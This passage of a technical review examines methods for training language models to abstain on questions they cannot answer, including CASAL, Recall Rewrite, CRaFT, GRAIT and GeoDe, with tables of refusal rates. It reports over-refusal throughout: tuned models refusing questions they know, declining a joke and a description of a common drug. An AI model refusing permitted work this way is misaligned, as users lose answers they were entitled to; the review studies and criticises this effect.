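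On new ParaRel subjects, though, all three models were at least twice as likely as on the training subjects to refuse questions that their original versions could answer. Average precision does not measure this increase because it doesn't depend on whether the model actually refuses. On MMLU, the 13B model did about as well on new subjects as on the training subjects, but it was not very selective on either. The 3B model refused nearly every question. Its original accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so refusing lost few correct answers that weren't guesses.

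Zhang and colleagues also tested both versions on questions with no true answer, such as those about invented animals. The padding version expressed doubt about 87% to 99% of them, compared with 1% to 35% for ordinary tuning, and the replacement version refused 98% or more. The tests did not include answerable questions from the same datasets, so a high refusal rate could come from a model that refuses almost any unfamiliar-looking question, as the 3B model did on MMLU.

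### CASAL: training the signal directly

If pre-trained models already carry a general signal of ignorance, a developer could train on that signal instead of hoping that fine-tuning finds it. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with CASAL, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method works as follows:

1. Ask the model each question ten times. If at least seven answers are right, the question is known. If at least seven are wrong, it is unknown. Drop the rest.
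2. Record the hidden state *a* at the last token of each question in layer 16. Subtract the average state for known questions from the average for unknown ones. The result is a vector *v* that points from "known" towards "unknown".
3. Give each question a target state: *a* + 4*v* if it is unknown and *a* − 4*v* if it is known.
4. Train part of layer 16 to produce these targets, using the squared distance from them as the loss, then put the new weights back into the model.

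Ordinary steering adds *v* while a model runs, and someone has to decide when to add it. CASAL builds that decision into the layer by training it to push known and unknown questions in opposite directions. To do this, the layer must learn to distinguish the two using the state it receives from the layer below.

CASAL's training includes no written refusals. The chat model already knew how to word them, since the untuned Llama abstained on about half of the unknown questions in TriviaQA. CASAL therefore tests whether a model can use an existing signal to trigger an existing response more reliably, not whether a model that never abstains could learn to.

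The loss also treats overlapping questions differently from ordinary refusal tuning. Suppose the layer cannot tell a group of questions apart, and that *d*ᵤ and *d*ₖ are the densities of unknown and known questions in that group. The squared loss is smallest when the layer moves them all to

*a* + 4*v* × (*d*ᵤ − *d*ₖ) / (*d*ᵤ + *d*ₖ)

If the two densities are equal, the pushes cancel and the model behaves as it did before. Training on equal numbers of written refusals and answers would instead leave the model about equally likely to refuse or answer. This difference may be one reason CASAL causes less over-refusal. But it does not help with errors that look like knowledge. Where known questions outnumber such errors by three to one, the best the layer can do is move both by −2*v*, which makes the model more willing to answer.

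Yang and colleagues tested CASAL outside its training data and compared it with refusal tuning on written responses. Each cell in the table gives the share of unknown questions the model answered, then the share of known questions it refused.

| Training and test questions | Untuned | Refusal tuning | CASAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA from Wikipedia, same source | 48.2% / 9.1% | 24.4% / 14.8% | 20.5% / 8.3% |
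| TriviaQA from Wikipedia, then from the web | 50.7% / 7.9% | 35.4% / 15.1% | 32.4% / 11.7% |
| PopQA, one group, then another | 74.4% / 18.2% | 24.0% / 20.9% | 23.4% / 19.1% |
| TriviaQA, then EntityQA | 50.7% / 12.9% | 23.1% / 29.8% | 11.7% / 13.8% |

Both methods transferred to every new test set. On TriviaQA questions from the web and on PopQA, CASAL caught slightly more errors than refusal tuning and refused slightly fewer known questions. On EntityQA, CASAL did much better on both measures. Refusal tuning raised refusals of known questions there from 12.9% to 29.8%, while CASAL raised them by less than one percentage point.

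The untuned model's EntityQA score of 50.74% may be a copying mistake. That score and the model's 95.82% accuracy on known questions are identical to the figures reported for TriviaQA questions from the web, and the same paper elsewhere gives the model's accuracy on known EntityQA questions as 88.59%. The size of the improvement from 50.7% to 11.7% is therefore uncertain, but the comparison between the two tuned models doesn't depend on the untuned model's score.

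EntityQA is also an easier test than TriviaQA, CASAL's training dataset, even though it is labelled "out-of-domain". Its questions are the ones about songs, films, cities and players that Ferrando and colleagues used to find familiarity features. Llama failed on 86% of them, compared with 22% on TriviaQA, so most EntityQA errors come from obscure subjects, where the signal of ignorance should be strongest. CASAL and every other method in the comparison left fewer errors on EntityQA than on TriviaQA (11.7% against 18.2% for CASAL).

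CASAL needs little data, which supports the idea that the signal exists before training. With 640 examples, it matched or beat refusal tuning and two other standard methods that used 12,800. It is hard to see how a model could learn to recognise what it doesn't know across all of TriviaQA from 640 questions if it didn't already represent this internally.

When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, CASAL had little effect on how often the model refused known questions. The refusal rate went from 7.9% to 7.3% on TriviaQA, from 8.9% to 6.8% on EntityQA and from 18.2% to 19.9% on PopQA. Accuracy on known PopQA questions changed more, falling from 91.1% to 85.1%. Yang and colleagues also trained a vision-language model on photographs of dishes. After training, it answered 33% of unknown questions, down from 72%, but refused 25% of known ones, up from 14%.

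All these figures leave out borderline questions, because the seven-out-of-ten rule excludes them from both the known and unknown groups. By the paper's counts, they make up 3% to 7% of each text dataset. The omission is small, but these are the questions on which deciding whether to abstain would be hardest for a model.

Yang and colleagues also found that hallucinations fell as the hidden states of known and unknown questions moved apart. A curve fitted to silhouette scores, which measure how well two clusters separate, explained 94.5% of the variation in the hallucination rate. They take this as evidence that the method works by sharpening the model's boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't. The correlation is weaker evidence than the 94.5% suggests, because the loss pushes the two groups apart directly, so any quantity that changed steadily during training would also track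 the separation closely.

### From ordinary instructions to invented concepts

R-Tuning and CASAL train on questions with short answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) started from 3,468 ordinary user requests with human-written responses, and asked whether removing unknown facts from the responses would change how a model handles questions it can't answer.

Their main method, Recall Rewrite, splits each response into claims. An auxiliary model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The auxiliary model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it writes a refusal instead, which happened 302 times with Qwen3-4B.

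Becker and colleagues tested the tuned Qwen model on UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The answerable questions serve as the control that the R-Tuning tests lacked. The table's refusal rates for answerable questions are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Type of unanswerable question | Ordinary tuning: unanswerable refused | Ordinary tuning: answerable refused | Recall Rewrite: unanswerable refused | Recall Rewrite: answerable refused |
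|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% | 12% | 64% | 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% | 12% | 66% | 27% |
| Ordinary question with invented nouns | 51% | 24% | 79% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite raised refusals everywhere, but it improved the model's choices only where the questions contained made-up words. The share of correct decisions about whether to refuse rose from 66.1% to 69.9% for invented concepts and from 63.3% to 65.9% for invented nouns, but fell from 72.6% to 70.8% for false premises. A false-premise question, such as why mice can catch cats, contains only familiar words, so a signal for unfamiliar names would not flag it. This pattern is consistent with the model mostly transferring an ability to detect unfamiliarity. However, each method had only one training run and the differences are only a few points, so the result needs repeating.

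Refusal transferred well to requests for biographies. Recall Rewrite refused to write about 252 of 500 people. Fewer than 40% of the ordinarily tuned model's claims were true for 224 of them, and its biography was mostly correct for only one. On a second set of 500 subjects, with fewer obscure ones, Recall Rewrite refused 55, and at least 70% of the ordinary model's claims were true for 8 of them. It declined to describe Lovenox, a common blood thinner, although the ordinary model made 21 claims about the drug, all correct.

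Becker and colleagues then kept the same 302 refusals and the same 1,777 other prompts, but changed the mix of known and unknown claims in the responses to those other prompts.

| Factual claims in the other responses | Biographies refused, of 500 |
|---|---|
| All known | 214 |
| Half known | 13 |
| None known | 4 |

The refusals had almost no effect on prompts about new people unless the other answers stayed within what the model could recall. This agrees with the control experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which refusals assigned without regard to familiarity did not teach a model when to refuse. If half the answers in a training set contain facts the model doesn't know, the model is trained to answer about as often as to refuse when it lacks the facts. Developers who add a small refusal set to a large, unfiltered instruction dataset may create this conflict. The responses also grew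 shorter as the share of known claims fell, from 16.5 to 13.8 claims per response, but this seems unlikely to explain a drop from 214 refusals to 13.

Abstention also transferred to some tasks where it was inappropriate. On a test of instruction-following, Recall Rewrite refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly creative tasks. When asked for a short joke about a man who works for the US tax authority, it replied that it had insufficient information. The training data included a few refusals of prompts such as "Tell me a funny joke!", and the model seems to have extended them to creative writing.

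Abstention did not transfer to arithmetic. Recall Rewrite got about 19% of 1,319 school mathematics problems wrong and refused none of them. The method treats general reasoning as always known, so its training included no refusals that followed from a failure to reason. The ordinary model didn't refuse any of these problems either, and the format of the test may discourage refusals. Even so, a general ability to detect likely errors should have produced at least a few refusals. The result fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes for errors in one kind of task often fail on another.

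One result suggests that the skill extends beyond declining whole subjects. On the 444 subjects in the second set that both models answered, Recall Rewrite made 42% fewer false claims per response than the ordinary model (2.6 against 4.5) but only 19% fewer true ones (13.8 against 17.1). It was leaving out shaky details about subjects it knew something about. In one response, it dropped the false statement that the Brandenburg Gate commemorates the Peace of Westphalia. A refusal-tuned model that gives one-line answers can't do this, because a single detail is the whole answer. However, Recall Rewrite made more false claims than the ordinary model on 78 of the 444 subjects.

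### When refusals follow the topic

A refusal can also spread because a model has learned to avoid a topic. In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025) studied this kind of spread. They took 394 harmless concepts, such as rivers, from a public database and used prompting, steering or fine-tuning to make six models abstain from answering questions about each one. They then asked about narrower concepts, such as the Nile, and about related ones that the models should still discuss, such as oceans.

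With most techniques, models abstained on more than 80% of questions about the target concept. On questions about narrower concepts, abstention fell by 19% on average. It fell by 21% to 26% with prompting and steering, but by only 7% with supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data already included 20 questions about narrower concepts for each target, so that technique had to generalise less.

These models already knew what the Nile was, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether a model can detect its own ignorance. But it shows how far a learned rule about a topic can spread. A refusal-tuned model that had learned to refuse by topic could do well on new questions about minor footballers it didn't know, but it would also refuse questions about one it did know. Refusal rates on known questions within the same topic would reveal this shortcut, which a rate averaged over a whole dataset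 may hide.

### What counts as a refusal

Many of these results rest on software that searches replies for certain phrases. Yang and colleagues count a reply to an unknown question as free of hallucination if it contains a phrase such as "do not have information". After CASAL training, Llama sometimes used such a phrase and then continued its reply. In one sample, when asked about the mother of Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, it replied that it had no information about him, then suggested a different duke with the same title and gave his years of birth and death. This reply counts as an abstention whether or not the second duke existed.

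Some answers are also wrongly counted as refusals, because the list includes phrases as common as "difficult to" and "do not have". The untuned Llama was scored as refusing 18.2% of known PopQA questions and answering 91.1% correctly. These figures add up to 109%, so if they cover the same replies, as the definitions imply, at least 9% of replies were counted as both refusals and correct answers. The baseline for over-refusal is therefore too high, and small changes from it, such as CASAL's 1.7-point rise on PopQA, are hard to interpret.

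Vasisht and colleagues labelled 934 replies by hand and found that phrase matching alone had a false-positive rate of 13.1%. Adding a check on reply length reduced this to 8.8%, because it catches some replies that begin with a refusal and then comply.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, used a language model as a judge instead of phrase matching. They asked three vision-language models questions that could not be answered from the accompanying image, and the judge recorded separately whether each reply contained both a refusal and a real attempt at an answer. Fine-tuning raised refusals more than changes to the hidden states did, but it could also produce these mixed replies, which phrase matching would score as complete successes. A model can evidently learn the words of a refusal without learning to withhold the answer.

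The same study found that refusal rates depend heavily on the prompt. An instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate by 30 percentage points when placed before the question and by 45 when placed after it. In the smallest model, even an instruction to refuse only harmful requests raised the rate by up to 13 points, although every question was harmless. Differences of 10 or 20 points between papers that use different prompts may therefore be due to the prompts rather than the training.

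### How a good average can hide one cause of error

These tests show that abstention can generalise to questions very different from the training data. They are much less informative about errors caused by strong but misleading associations, because questions about invented animals and obscure songs produce few such errors.

Zhang et al. and Yang et al. report their results by dataset and subject, not by why the model was wrong. If CASAL still answers 11.7% of the unknown questions in EntityQA, there could be a cause of error, accounting for up to 11.7% of those questions, on which it never abstains.

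A model's average refusal rate depends on which errors the test contains. Cheang and colleagues measured refusal rates of 82% for unassociated errors and 28% for associated ones. At these rates, a model would refuse about 81% of its errors on the least popular people, where only about 1% of errors were associated, and about 66% on the most popular third, where 29% were associated. A researcher who trained on questions about famous people and tested on obscure ones would therefore see the same model refuse more of its errors out of domain.

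The false-premise questions in UnknownBench are its closest test of a harder cause of error, and Recall Rewrite failed to improve the model's choices on them. Associated errors are harder to collect because researchers have to intervene in the model to identify them. Grouping test questions by how well known their subjects are would be an easier substitute, as long as each group also included questions that the original model answered correctly.

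## Correct answers lost to over-refusal: measurements, causes and remedies

Cheng and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on about 79,000 TriviaQA questions, teaching it to refuse a question unless it had answered correctly in all ten attempts. Zhu and colleagues report that this tuning reduced accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions.

The two starting figures are the shares of test questions that the original model got right all ten times, not ordinary accuracies. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same model one attempt at the same questions, with a different prompt, it got 54.0% right on TriviaQA and 29.3% on Natural Questions. The real loss of correct answers was therefore probably nearer 25 points on TriviaQA and 13 on Natural Questions.

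For TriviaQA, Cheng and colleagues report enough detail to show how much of the loss came from refusal. The tuned model refused 43% of the questions labelled known, or 19.24% of all test questions. It answered the other known questions, which made up 25.81% of the total. Since it answered 28.57% of all questions correctly, at least 2.76% must have been correct answers to questions labelled unknown. Correct answers fell by 16.48 percentage points, from 45.05% to 28.57%. Refusals of known questions therefore account for more than the whole fall, and a few correct answers to "unknown" questions partly offset them. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for Natural Questions.

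The strict label also teaches the model to refuse questions that it usually gets right. The gap between 54.0% and 45.05% suggests that about 9 points of correct answers were on such questions. The developer asked for these refusals, but users still lose the answers.

Training longer or fitting the labels better doesn't necessarily reduce over-refusal. When Cheng and colleagues tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss tended to refuse many known questions, so they used the last checkpoint. Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model matches the labels on average, so it can be low even when the model refuses a large share of the questions it could answer correctly.

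### Choosing better or refusing more

A remedy for over-refusal can make the model better at telling questions it can answer from questions it can't, or it can move the threshold at which the model refuses. If the refusal rate falls on both kinds of question, the remedy may only have moved the threshold.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. Let *F* be the share of known questions that the tuned model refuses and *E* the share of unknown questions that it refuses. Suppose that the model's internal evidence of error follows a bell curve for each group, and that the two curves are equally wide. Then

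AUROC ≈ Φ[(z(*E*) − z(*F*)) / √2]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its inverse. Moving the threshold changes *E* and *F* together but leaves the estimate where it was. For the model that Cheng and colleagues tuned, *F* is 43% and *E* is 84%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.80.

Cheng and colleagues tried several alternatives to supervised tuning. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses. The model learns to prefer its correct answer to a refusal for a known question, and a refusal to its wrong answer for an unknown one. DPO therefore presents some refusals as mistakes, which supervised tuning never does. The researchers also trained a reward model on these pairs, which they used to pick the best of ten sampled responses and, separately, to train the model by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method.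 In their last variant, the prompt states a confidence level between 0 and 1, and the model learns from ten sets of labels with different cutoffs.

| Llama-2-7B-chat | TriviaQA: correct answers | TriviaQA: unknown questions refused | Natural Questions: correct answers | Natural Questions: unknown questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal prompt, no tuning | 37.4% | 54% | 19.8% | 55% |
| Supervised refusal tuning | 28.6% | 84% | 15.9% | 72% |
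| DPO | 39.3% | 70% | 20.9% | 61% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 74% | 20.6% | 63% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 74% | 23.1% | 56% |
| Stated confidence level | 27.4% | 88% | 15.4% | 76% |

DPO recovered nearly 11 points of correct answers on TriviaQA, but it also refused fewer unknown questions. If its answers to "unknown" questions were correct about a third of the time, as they were after supervised tuning, it refused roughly 24% of known questions. That implies an AUROC of about 0.81, almost the same as before, so DPO seems mainly to have moved the refusal threshold to a more useful level. The stated confidence level makes this threshold an explicit setting, so a user can ask for more or less caution without retraining the model.

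Training on labels made for a different model also shifted the refusal threshold. When Cheng and colleagues tuned Llama on labels made for Mistral-7B, it refused 61% of the questions it knew. With labels made for Baichuan2-7B, it refused 81%. Both sets contained many more refusals than the labels made for Llama. The implied AUROC was 0.79 with Mistral's labels and 0.75 with Baichuan's, so the main problem was excess refusals, though Baichuan's labels also made Llama somewhat worse at separating questions it knew from those it didn't.

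### Static conflict

Zhu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. One, a static conflict, occurs when two questions with similar hidden states have different training targets, an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other. The model may then refuse both.

To measure static conflict, the researchers take each refusal example, find the answer example whose hidden state is most similar to it, and check whether their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold:

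conflict rate = (refusal examples with an answer example above the threshold) / (all refusal examples)

They used the hidden state of the question's last token in the last layer. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.97, which corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees between the two vectors, they found substantial conflict in several combinations of model and dataset.

The measure is suggestive but hard to interpret. All the prompts share a template and end with the same words, which raises the similarity between any two questions. The rate also rises with the number of answer examples, because each refusal example then has more chances of a close match. Two states with a similarity of 0.97 may still differ consistently in one direction, which a model could use to separate them. It would be useful to compare this rate with how often an answer example has another answer example equally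 close. If the two rates were the same, proximity would carry no information about whether the model knows the answer, and the conflict would be much more serious.

### Dynamic conflict

A dynamic conflict arises when the model becomes able to answer a question during tuning but is still trained to reply "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues find such questions by running a "rehearsal", a brief round of training on questions the model already answers well, and then testing the model again.

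After the rehearsal, the probability that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to the correct option rose on 69% of low-scoring MMLU questions, but on only 13% of the 8,867 questions where it had started at 50% or more. This suggests that the rehearsal simply made the model less confident, rather than recovering knowledge. Probability would then move from the model's top option to the others, so the correct option would gain where the model had been wrong and lose where it had been right. Some of the asymmetry arises because 1,629 questions started above 99% and had little room to rise.

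On TriviaQA, the share of low-scoring questions that improved rose from 12% to 22.5% when the researchers used 8,000 rehearsal examples instead of 1,000. Dynamic conflict probably occurs, but these figures don't show how much over-refusal it causes.

### How CRaFT selects its examples

CRaFT, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, removes examples that are likely to produce either conflict:

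1. Measure the model's correctness and certainty on every question. For multiple choice, correctness is the probability of the right option, and certainty is high when the probabilities are concentrated on one option. For open questions, the model answers ten times; correctness is the share of right answers, and certainty is the average similarity between the answers.
2. Run the rehearsal on a copy of the model and measure correctness again.
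3. Treat questions at or above a correctness cutoff as candidates for answers. Treat those below it as candidates for refusals only if their correctness fell during the rehearsal, and drop the rest.
4. Keep the answer candidates with the highest certainty and the refusal candidates with the lowest.
5. Replace the targets of the refusal candidates with "I don't know" and fine-tune the original model on the result.

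The third step cannot work exactly as written for open questions. If the model gets a question wrong ten times out of ten, its correctness on that question is zero and can't fall, so the rule would drop the clearest cases of ignorance. Elsewhere the paper describes excluding only questions whose correctness rises, and the researchers probably did that here.

The MMLU numbers are also inconsistent. With a cutoff of 50%, the filter would leave about 1,600 refusal candidates, but a training set of 5,000 examples with four refusals per answer needs 4,000. Either the cutoff was higher or the refusal set was smaller. Either difference would affect how readily the tuned model refuses, independently of any reduction in conflict.

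### A better score with more correct answers lost

Zhu and colleagues compared CRaFT with the plain recipe, which labels questions by correctness alone. The table adds the estimated AUROC for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, assuming that tuning made the model withhold some answers and left the others unchanged.

| Test and method | Right | Wrong | Refused | THS | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 66.8% | 33.1% | – | 0 | – |
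| MMLU, refusal prompt only | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 15.6 | 0.67 |
| MMLU, plain recipe | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 20.4 | 0.83 |
| MMLU, CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 34.0 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA, original | 66.8% | 33.2% | – | 0 | – |
| TriviaQA, refusal prompt only | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% | 12.0 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA, plain recipe | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 18.8 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA, CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 21.5 | 0.72 |

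On MMLU, the plain recipe reduced correct answers by 2.9 points and CRaFT reduced them by 13.5, so CRaFT increased the over-refusal it was designed to reduce. CRaFT still gets a much higher Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), because it also cut wrong answers from 21.6% to 9.6%.

Most of that improvement seems to come from a change of threshold. If the plainly tuned model had refused more readily, until it lost as many correct answers as CRaFT did, it would have had an error rate of about 10.3% and a THS of about 32.5, based on its implied AUROC of 0.83. CRaFT's better selection would explain only one or two of the 13.6 points it gained. On ARC-c, a multiple-choice science test, CRaFT raised THS from 12.2 to 21.4 even though the implied AUROC fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.76.

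The score rises because of how THS weights errors. Answering a question that has a chance *p* of being wrong adds (1 − *p*) to the score on average and subtracts *p* × *c*₀/*w*₀, where *c*₀ and *w*₀ are the original model's shares of right and wrong answers. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if *p* is below *w*₀/(*c*₀ + *w*₀), the original model's error rate. On MMLU, refusing gives a higher expected score than answering for any question with more than a 33% chance of error, including one that the model would get right 60% of the time. Refusing such questions may be sensible for a medical assistant, but it would be a poor choice for a quiz app.

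CRaFT improved selection for the older Llama-2-7B-chat. On TriviaQA, the implied AUROC rose from 0.76 with the plain recipe to 0.79. Using certainty without the rehearsal filter gave almost the same AUROC and kept 45.2% of answers correct, compared with 41.3% for the plain recipe, but the error rate was 2 points higher. This is the clearest reduction of over-refusal in the paper.

The size of the rehearsal set also had a large effect on CRaFT's results. Across four versions that differed only in this size, Llama-3's THS on MMLU ranged from 27.7 to 34.0. The headline result comes from the best version, but all four beat the plain recipe.

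### When ordinary tuning already loses the answers

The same training transferred badly to Natural Questions. Llama-3 originally got 40.3% of these questions right and 59.7% wrong.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Refused | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal prompt only | 31.1% | 38.6% | 30.3% | 5.0 |
| Ordinary tuning on TriviaQA | 21.0% | 48.5% | 30.5% | −11.7 |
| Plain refusal recipe | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% | −0.1 |
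| CRaFT | 19.0% | 27.5% | 53.5% | 0.4 |

Both refusal-tuned models did about as well as random refusal. Telling the untuned model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer worked better than either kind of refusal tuning.

Refusal labels don't explain the whole loss, because ordinary tuning on TriviaQA used none and did even worse. The ordinarily tuned model was right on 30% of the questions it attempted, down from 40% before tuning. Tuning may have damaged its recall or its handling of a different style of question. The scoring may also have contributed, since it accepts any reply that contains a reference answer, and a chat model's longer replies are more likely to contain one.

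The plain recipe would have a THS of about 6 and CRaFT about 7 if they were measured against the ordinarily tuned model instead of the original. Both models therefore probably refused with some skill, but this only made up for the answers that fine-tuning had made wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinarily tuned model was trained on 10,000 answers and the refusal-tuned ones on about a fifth as many.

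### GRAIT: choosing examples by their gradients

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, choose refusal examples by estimating what each would do to the rest of the training set. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it changes the weights. If two examples have gradients that point the same way, a small training step on one also lowers the loss on the other, by approximately

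η × ∇L(training example) · ∇L(other example)

where η is the size of the step. GRAIT keeps the refusal examples whose gradients agree most with the average gradient for refusing unknown questions. It then gives each one a weight based on a second product:

∇L(*x*) · [average gradient for refusing unknown questions − average gradient for refusing known questions]

An example gets a large weight if training on it makes the model refuse unknown questions but not known ones. Few examples separate these two effects well. Across the refusal examples for MMLU, the effects had a correlation of 0.886, and the researchers concluded that over-refusal "can only be alleviated, but not completely eliminated". A strong correlation is to be expected because every target has the same wording, and part of each gradient makes that wording more likely after any question.

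The weights meant to reduce over-refusal had little effect. With them, Llama-3 got 50.4% of MMLU questions right and 6.9% wrong, and without them 49.6% and 7.0%. The choice of known examples mattered far more:

| Known examples used with GRAIT, Llama-3 on MMLU | Right | Wrong | THS | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the highest correctness | 50.4% | 6.9% | 36.4 | 0.86 |
| A random selection | 61.4% | 20.5% | 20.0 | 0.78 |
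| Those with the lowest correctness | 64.0% | 25.3% | 12.9 | 0.76 |

When its known questions were chosen at random, GRAIT scored no better than the plain recipe, which had a THS of 20.4. Most of GRAIT's advantage on this test therefore seems to come from pairing refusals with the easiest known questions, which CRaFT also does. The easy examples improved selection and made the model refuse much more.

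GRAIT has a stronger result on TriviaQA, where all the compared models used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Llama-3 answered 56.6% of questions correctly and 28.3% incorrectly with the plain recipe, and 55.3% correctly and 18.3% incorrectly with GRAIT. GRAIT avoided 10 points of errors and lost only 1.3 points of correct answers, so it was better at selecting which questions to refuse. But Zhu and colleagues got almost the same THS from the plain recipe when they trained all the weights in their CRaFT experiments (18.8, against 18.5 for GRAIT with LoRA). GRAIT may therefore mainly have made up for what LoRA failed to learn.

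The two papers' results on Natural Questions depended heavily on the training procedure. With the plain recipe, Llama-3 refused 57% of the questions when the researchers trained all its weights and none when they used LoRA. Even with GRAIT, the THS on Natural Questions was negative, at −4.4. For Llama-2, GRAIT transferred better to ARC-c, where it cut wrong answers from 38.1% to 26.5% and kept correct answers within one percentage point of the plain recipe's.

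### GeoDe: removing examples near a probe's boundary

*Purging the Gray Zone*, by An, Lou and colleagues (2026), looks for ambiguous examples in the hidden states themselves. Their method, GeoDe, first trains a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The probe defines a flat boundary, and the distance of a hidden state **x** from it is

*d*(**x**) = |**w** · **x** + *b*| / ‖**w**‖

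where **w** and *b* are the probe's learned weights. GeoDe keeps the quarter of the remaining questions that lie farthest from the boundary. Those on the unknown side get "I don't know" as the target, and those on the known side keep the reference answer. One version reads the hidden state at the end of the question and the other at the end of the model's answer.

Among the tenth of questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, so it barely separated the known ones from the unknown ones. An and colleagues treat these labels as noise, caused for example by lucky guesses.

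The main score is the harmonic mean of two F1 values, one for answering known questions and one for refusing unknown ones. With the probe at the end of the question, GeoDe raised Llama-3's score over R-Tuning from 74.4 to 77.1 on TriviaQA and from 58.7 to 64.0 on Natural Questions. For Qwen3-8B, the scores rose from 75.0 to 77.6 and from 58.7 to 61.6. Both F1 values rose in all four cases. This suggests that GeoDe improves the selection of which questions to refuse, although both values can also rise when a model that refuses far too often starts to refuse less.

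Distance from the boundary affected scores, but less than the term "gray zone" might suggest. Qwen3 scored 77.6 on TriviaQA when trained on the farthest quarter of the examples, 74.6 on a middle quarter and 73.2 on the nearest. Training on the nearest quarter may have done so little harm because its labels come from the probe, so they follow the hidden states consistently even where they are wrong about the answer. Keeping only the farthest 6% lowered the score to 68.1, probably because too few examples remained.

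A simpler filter than GeoDe's works nearly as well. An and colleagues also trained Qwen3 only on questions it got right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. The resulting model scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions. GeoDe scored higher with its probe at the end of the question, but 75.6 and 60.0 with the probe at the end of the answer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing borderline questions by any reasonable method.

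The researchers use plain rates of right and wrong answers to compare GeoDe with the other methods only in a reading test. In this test, the model receives a passage containing the answer and sometimes a second passage that is related but unhelpful. Combining those rates with the F1 values shows which questions the tuned models refused. A question counts as "known" here if the original model answered it correctly when given the passage.

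| Training data, by where the probe reads | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful passage, end of question, no filter | 14% | 35% | 0.69 |
| Helpful passage, end of question, GeoDe | 31% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Helpful passage, end of answer, no filter | 24% | 56% | 0.73 |
| Helpful passage, end of answer, GeoDe | 23% | 65% | 0.79 |
| Unhelpful passage added, end of question, no filter | 13% | 32% | 0.68 |
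| Unhelpful passage added, end of question, GeoDe | 30% | 56% | 0.68 |
| Unhelpful passage added, end of answer, no filter | 24% | 52% | 0.70 |
| Unhelpful passage added, end of answer, GeoDe | 24% | 51% | 0.70 |

Removing borderline examples more than doubled the refusal of known questions when the probe was at the end of the question, and left selection unchanged. When the probe was at the end of the answer, removing them improved selection if the model had only the helpful passage, but not if the unhelpful passage was also present. GeoDe was trained on trivia without passages, so this is a demanding test of transfer. The results also show that a combined score can rise even when over-refusal increases sharply.

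An and colleagues confirmed that the mix of answers and refusals in the training data controls the threshold. With 20,000 training examples in total, increasing the share of answers rather than refusals raised the rates of both correct and wrong answers. The effect was strong on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and weaker on the harder Natural Questions and SimpleQA. They conclude that this kind of tuning can't eliminate over-refusal and hallucination at the same time.

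### SEAL: a separate token for rejection

SEAL (selective abstention learning), which Huang, Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the training objective instead of filtering the data. According to An and colleagues, it adds a special rejection token to the model's vocabulary and moves probability towards that token when the model is uncertain.

A training objective that splits the target probability between the correct answer and a rejection token can avoid a sudden switch between answering and refusing. Suppose the rejection token gets probability *u*, which rises with the model's uncertainty, and the correct answer gets 1 − *u*. Two similar questions with *u* at 0.48 and 0.52 then have almost the same target, whereas a cutoff at 0.5 would give them opposite labels. After training, the developer can choose how probable the rejection token must be before the system withholds an answer.

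A rejection token would make the threshold for abstaining easier to adjust, but it would improve the selection of which questions to answer only if training also made the model's uncertainty a better guide to its errors. A model that is confident in a wrong answer would put little probability on the token.

### What happens to borderline questions in use

Users will still ask borderline questions even if developers remove them from the training set. GeoDe keeps only the quarter of its training questions that lie farthest from the boundary. If users' questions resemble the full set, about three-quarters of them will lie closer to the boundary than any example the model trained on.

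Suppose a model gets 40% of a group of similar questions wrong. In unfiltered training data, 40% of those questions are labelled for refusal, and the model's chance of refusing them tends towards that share. If a filter removes these questions, the model has to extrapolate from clear cases, and the point where it switches from answering to refusing depends on the mix of remaining examples and the details of training. A refusal is then weak evidence of how likely the answer was to be wrong.

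The filters also remove the two classes unevenly. GRAIT keeps only the most reliably correct known questions but selects refusals from every question below its cutoff. Refusals may therefore outnumber answers by much more in the middle region than overall, which would teach the model to refuse there. This would explain why training on the easiest known examples produced both the fewest errors on MMLU and the greatest loss of correct answers.

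A question's distance from the boundary can also change with its context. An and colleagues asked Qwen3 who Anakin Skywalker was, and the probe gave a 98% probability that the model could answer. The probability was 95% after a passage with the right answer, Darth Vader, and 59% after a second passage about the actor Jake Lloyd. The model then answered "Jake Lloyd". The question had started far from the boundary but was now in the region that GeoDe leaves out of training.

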